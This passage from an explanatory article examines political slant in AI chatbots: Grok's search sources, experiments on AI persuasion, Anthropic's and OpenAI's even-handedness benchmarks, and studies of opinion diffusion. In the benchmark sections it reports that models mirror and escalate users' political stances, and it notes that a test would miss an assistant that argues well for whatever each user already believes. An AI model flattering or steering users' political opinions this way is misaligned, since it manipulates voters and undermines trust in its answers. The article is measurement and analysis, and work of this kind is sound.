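In Convovo's test, Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, for 23%. The results also often included nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. The conservative sources may have caused Grok's Republican picks, but Grok also wrote the search queries, so an existing leaning could have shaped the results.

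Readers can't easily notice any of this. Aral and colleagues cite a Pew analysis in which people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits when Google displayed an AI summary and in 15% when it didn't. They also cite a clinician-checked audit of several models, in which 50% to 90% of the statements or responses were not fully supported by their sources. If a model writes things its sources don't contain, changing the list of sources won't reliably change the answer. The Princeton audit also suggests this, since ChatGPT's slant changed with the user while its sources stayed much the same.

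### How strongly a chatbot pulls

The model's predictions matter only if people move toward what an assistant tells them. Tomašev and colleagues cite several experiments in which people did. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about the person. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that people who wrote with the help of an opinionated model shifted toward its opinion. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites Potter and colleagues (2024) and Lin and colleagues (2025) as evidence that chatbots may sway voters.

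In the model, a person with no other contacts moves w/(1 + w) of the way from their innate opinion to the assistant's, so the 20% move in the conspiracy experiment corresponds to a weight of 0.25. In the three-person example, a common answer with that weight would lower polarization from 0.222 to 0.154 and move the average a fifth of the way toward *v*. The answer to an ordinary question about tariffs probably has a much weaker effect, because the conversations in the experiment were aimed at one belief and conspiracy theories are easier to refute with evidence than political positions.

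These experiments also distinguish two kinds of adaptation. An assistant can tailor its *arguments* to each user while steering everyone toward the same opinion. In the model, this raises *w*, which lowers polarization and strengthens the effect of any slant. Tailoring the *opinion* to each user instead raises polarization and leaves the average opinion unchanged. Evidence that personalization makes AI more persuasive therefore doesn't establish whether it divides people.

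People seldom ask an AI assistant how to vote. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) examined a week of 250,000 conversations and found that, of those in the United States, 0.51% were about elections or voting and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that by Election Day, more than 5% of American conversations on Claude.ai were about elections. Most people still wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures.

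An assistant's slant could matter most in those contests. A voter who has never heard of either judge has little innate opinion to weigh against the answer, so the assistant's relative weight is large. These contests also have little existing polarization for a common answer to reduce.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI score even-handedness

The companies that make assistants have their own tests for political bias. The day after Anthropic published its method, *Fortune* (2025) covered it in the context of the Trump administration's campaign against what the administration calls "woke AI". That campaign may help explain why the tests concentrate on slant toward one side.

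Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair come from opposing sides, such as one for an argument in favor of Democratic health policy and one for an argument in favor of Republican health policy. A Claude model grades whether the two responses are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

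The models weren't all tested under the same conditions. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can change the results appreciably.

Claude's scores have since risen. In April, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's later report on Claude Mythos 5.1 gives 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The score rose mainly because the newer model treated the two sides more equally when writing humorous stories and trying to convince the user. In October, Anthropic announced 99% for its three Claude 5.5 models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026).

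During training, Anthropic rewards Claude for responses that fit a written list of traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. In the Claude.ai system prompt, Anthropic also instructs Claude to treat viewpoints evenly.

The calculation above shows that the main score can detect a slant that moves the average but not mirroring, which raises polarization. An assistant with a fixed opinion would lose points because it would argue better for one side. But the test only compares the two responses with each other, so an assistant that argued equally well for whatever its user already believed would get full marks.

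A separate measure partly fills the gap by checking whether a response mentions opposing views. In 2025, Opus 4.1 mentioned them in 46% of responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. These rates are low partly because many requests asked for a one-sided text, and a user who wants a persuasive essay may reasonably not want a rebuttal.

OpenAI's test addresses mirroring directly. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults:

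- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance, which OpenAI calls escalation
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to answer without good reason

The worst bias scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Answers to neutral or mildly slanted questions were close to objective. Emotionally charged questions produced moderate bias, and strongly liberal ones produced more than strongly conservative ones. Escalation was among the three most common faults, so the models still mirrored users somewhat after the company's training.

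OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses, including recipes and computer code, show signs of political bias. Conversations about politics, policy or social issues made up 5.75% of American use of Claude in Anthropic's October analysis. If ChatGPT's share is similar, the rate among political answers could be as high as 0.17%, which is still low. A shift of 0.08 points in the average answer, like the one the Princeton group measured, would be hard to see in any single response.

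Both tests leave out much of what reaches users. OpenAI's test excludes web search, so its scores don't cover the choice of sources. Anthropic's test grades one response to one short request, mostly about American politics, so it can't detect slant that builds over a long conversation. A fixed set of questions also can't measure how an assistant uses months of memory about one person.

Outside checks have been small. The Stochastic Parrot, an AI-run website, criticized the pages it found on the 99% result for omitting the number of pairs, the grader and the margin of error. It ran its own test of 36 pairs with a judge from outside Anthropic, which found two Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. Even a perfect score on 36 pairs is consistent with a true rate as low as 90%, so the check is some evidence against large biases but can't confirm the 99% figure.

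It is also unclear whose judgment the scores reflect. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. AI graders may be more consistent because they apply the instructions more carefully, or because they share assumptions that people don't. The two models disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response was polite and neutral but hadn't done what the user asked.

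### Whether a balanced answer brings people closer together

The effect of an even-handed answer on opinions may depend on how readers treat it. If they treat it as a moderate opinion, they should move toward the middle, as in the common-answer calculation. If they treat it as a list of arguments and keep the ones they like, the answer itself doesn't move them toward any position, and at best it avoids adding to polarization.

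The neutral group in Sharma and colleagues' experiments comes closest to a test. Its 75 members used a balanced assistant and moved neither toward their own side nor away from it. We calculate a margin of error of about 0.15 points on the six-point scale from the published spread of responses. If participants started 1.5 points from the midpoint on average, the assistant moved them less than a tenth of the way there. The opposing assistant did no better at moderating people, although it made their essays more balanced. These results suggest that even-handed answers avoid doing harm but don't moderate people, though one short session is weak evidence about years of use.

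*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) measured polarization across a whole network, a grid of 25 positions that each held a statement for or against the claim that red meat causes cancer and heart disease. Over eight rounds, new participants read the neighboring statements, chose the one the group would be most likely to accept and rewrote it. The participants were either all people, all Grok agents or half of each.

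Polarization, measured as the average squared deviation on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from near 1 to 0.45 with people only, 0.36 with Grok only and 0.20 in the mixed network. Gaubert and colleagues suggest that AI agents may bridge opposing views. But they ran the human and mixed networks only once each. The 21 runs with Grok alone varied by about 0.3, judging from their confidence interval, so the 0.25 difference between the human and mixed networks could easily be chance.

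Participants were also instructed to write what they expected others to accept, which may not have been what they believed. This instruction affected polarization, which ended at 0.57 when Grok agents gave their own opinions instead. In the mixed network, polarization fell because the statements denying a link between red meat and disease disappeared, leaving only supportive and neutral ones. Their disappearance also moved the average.
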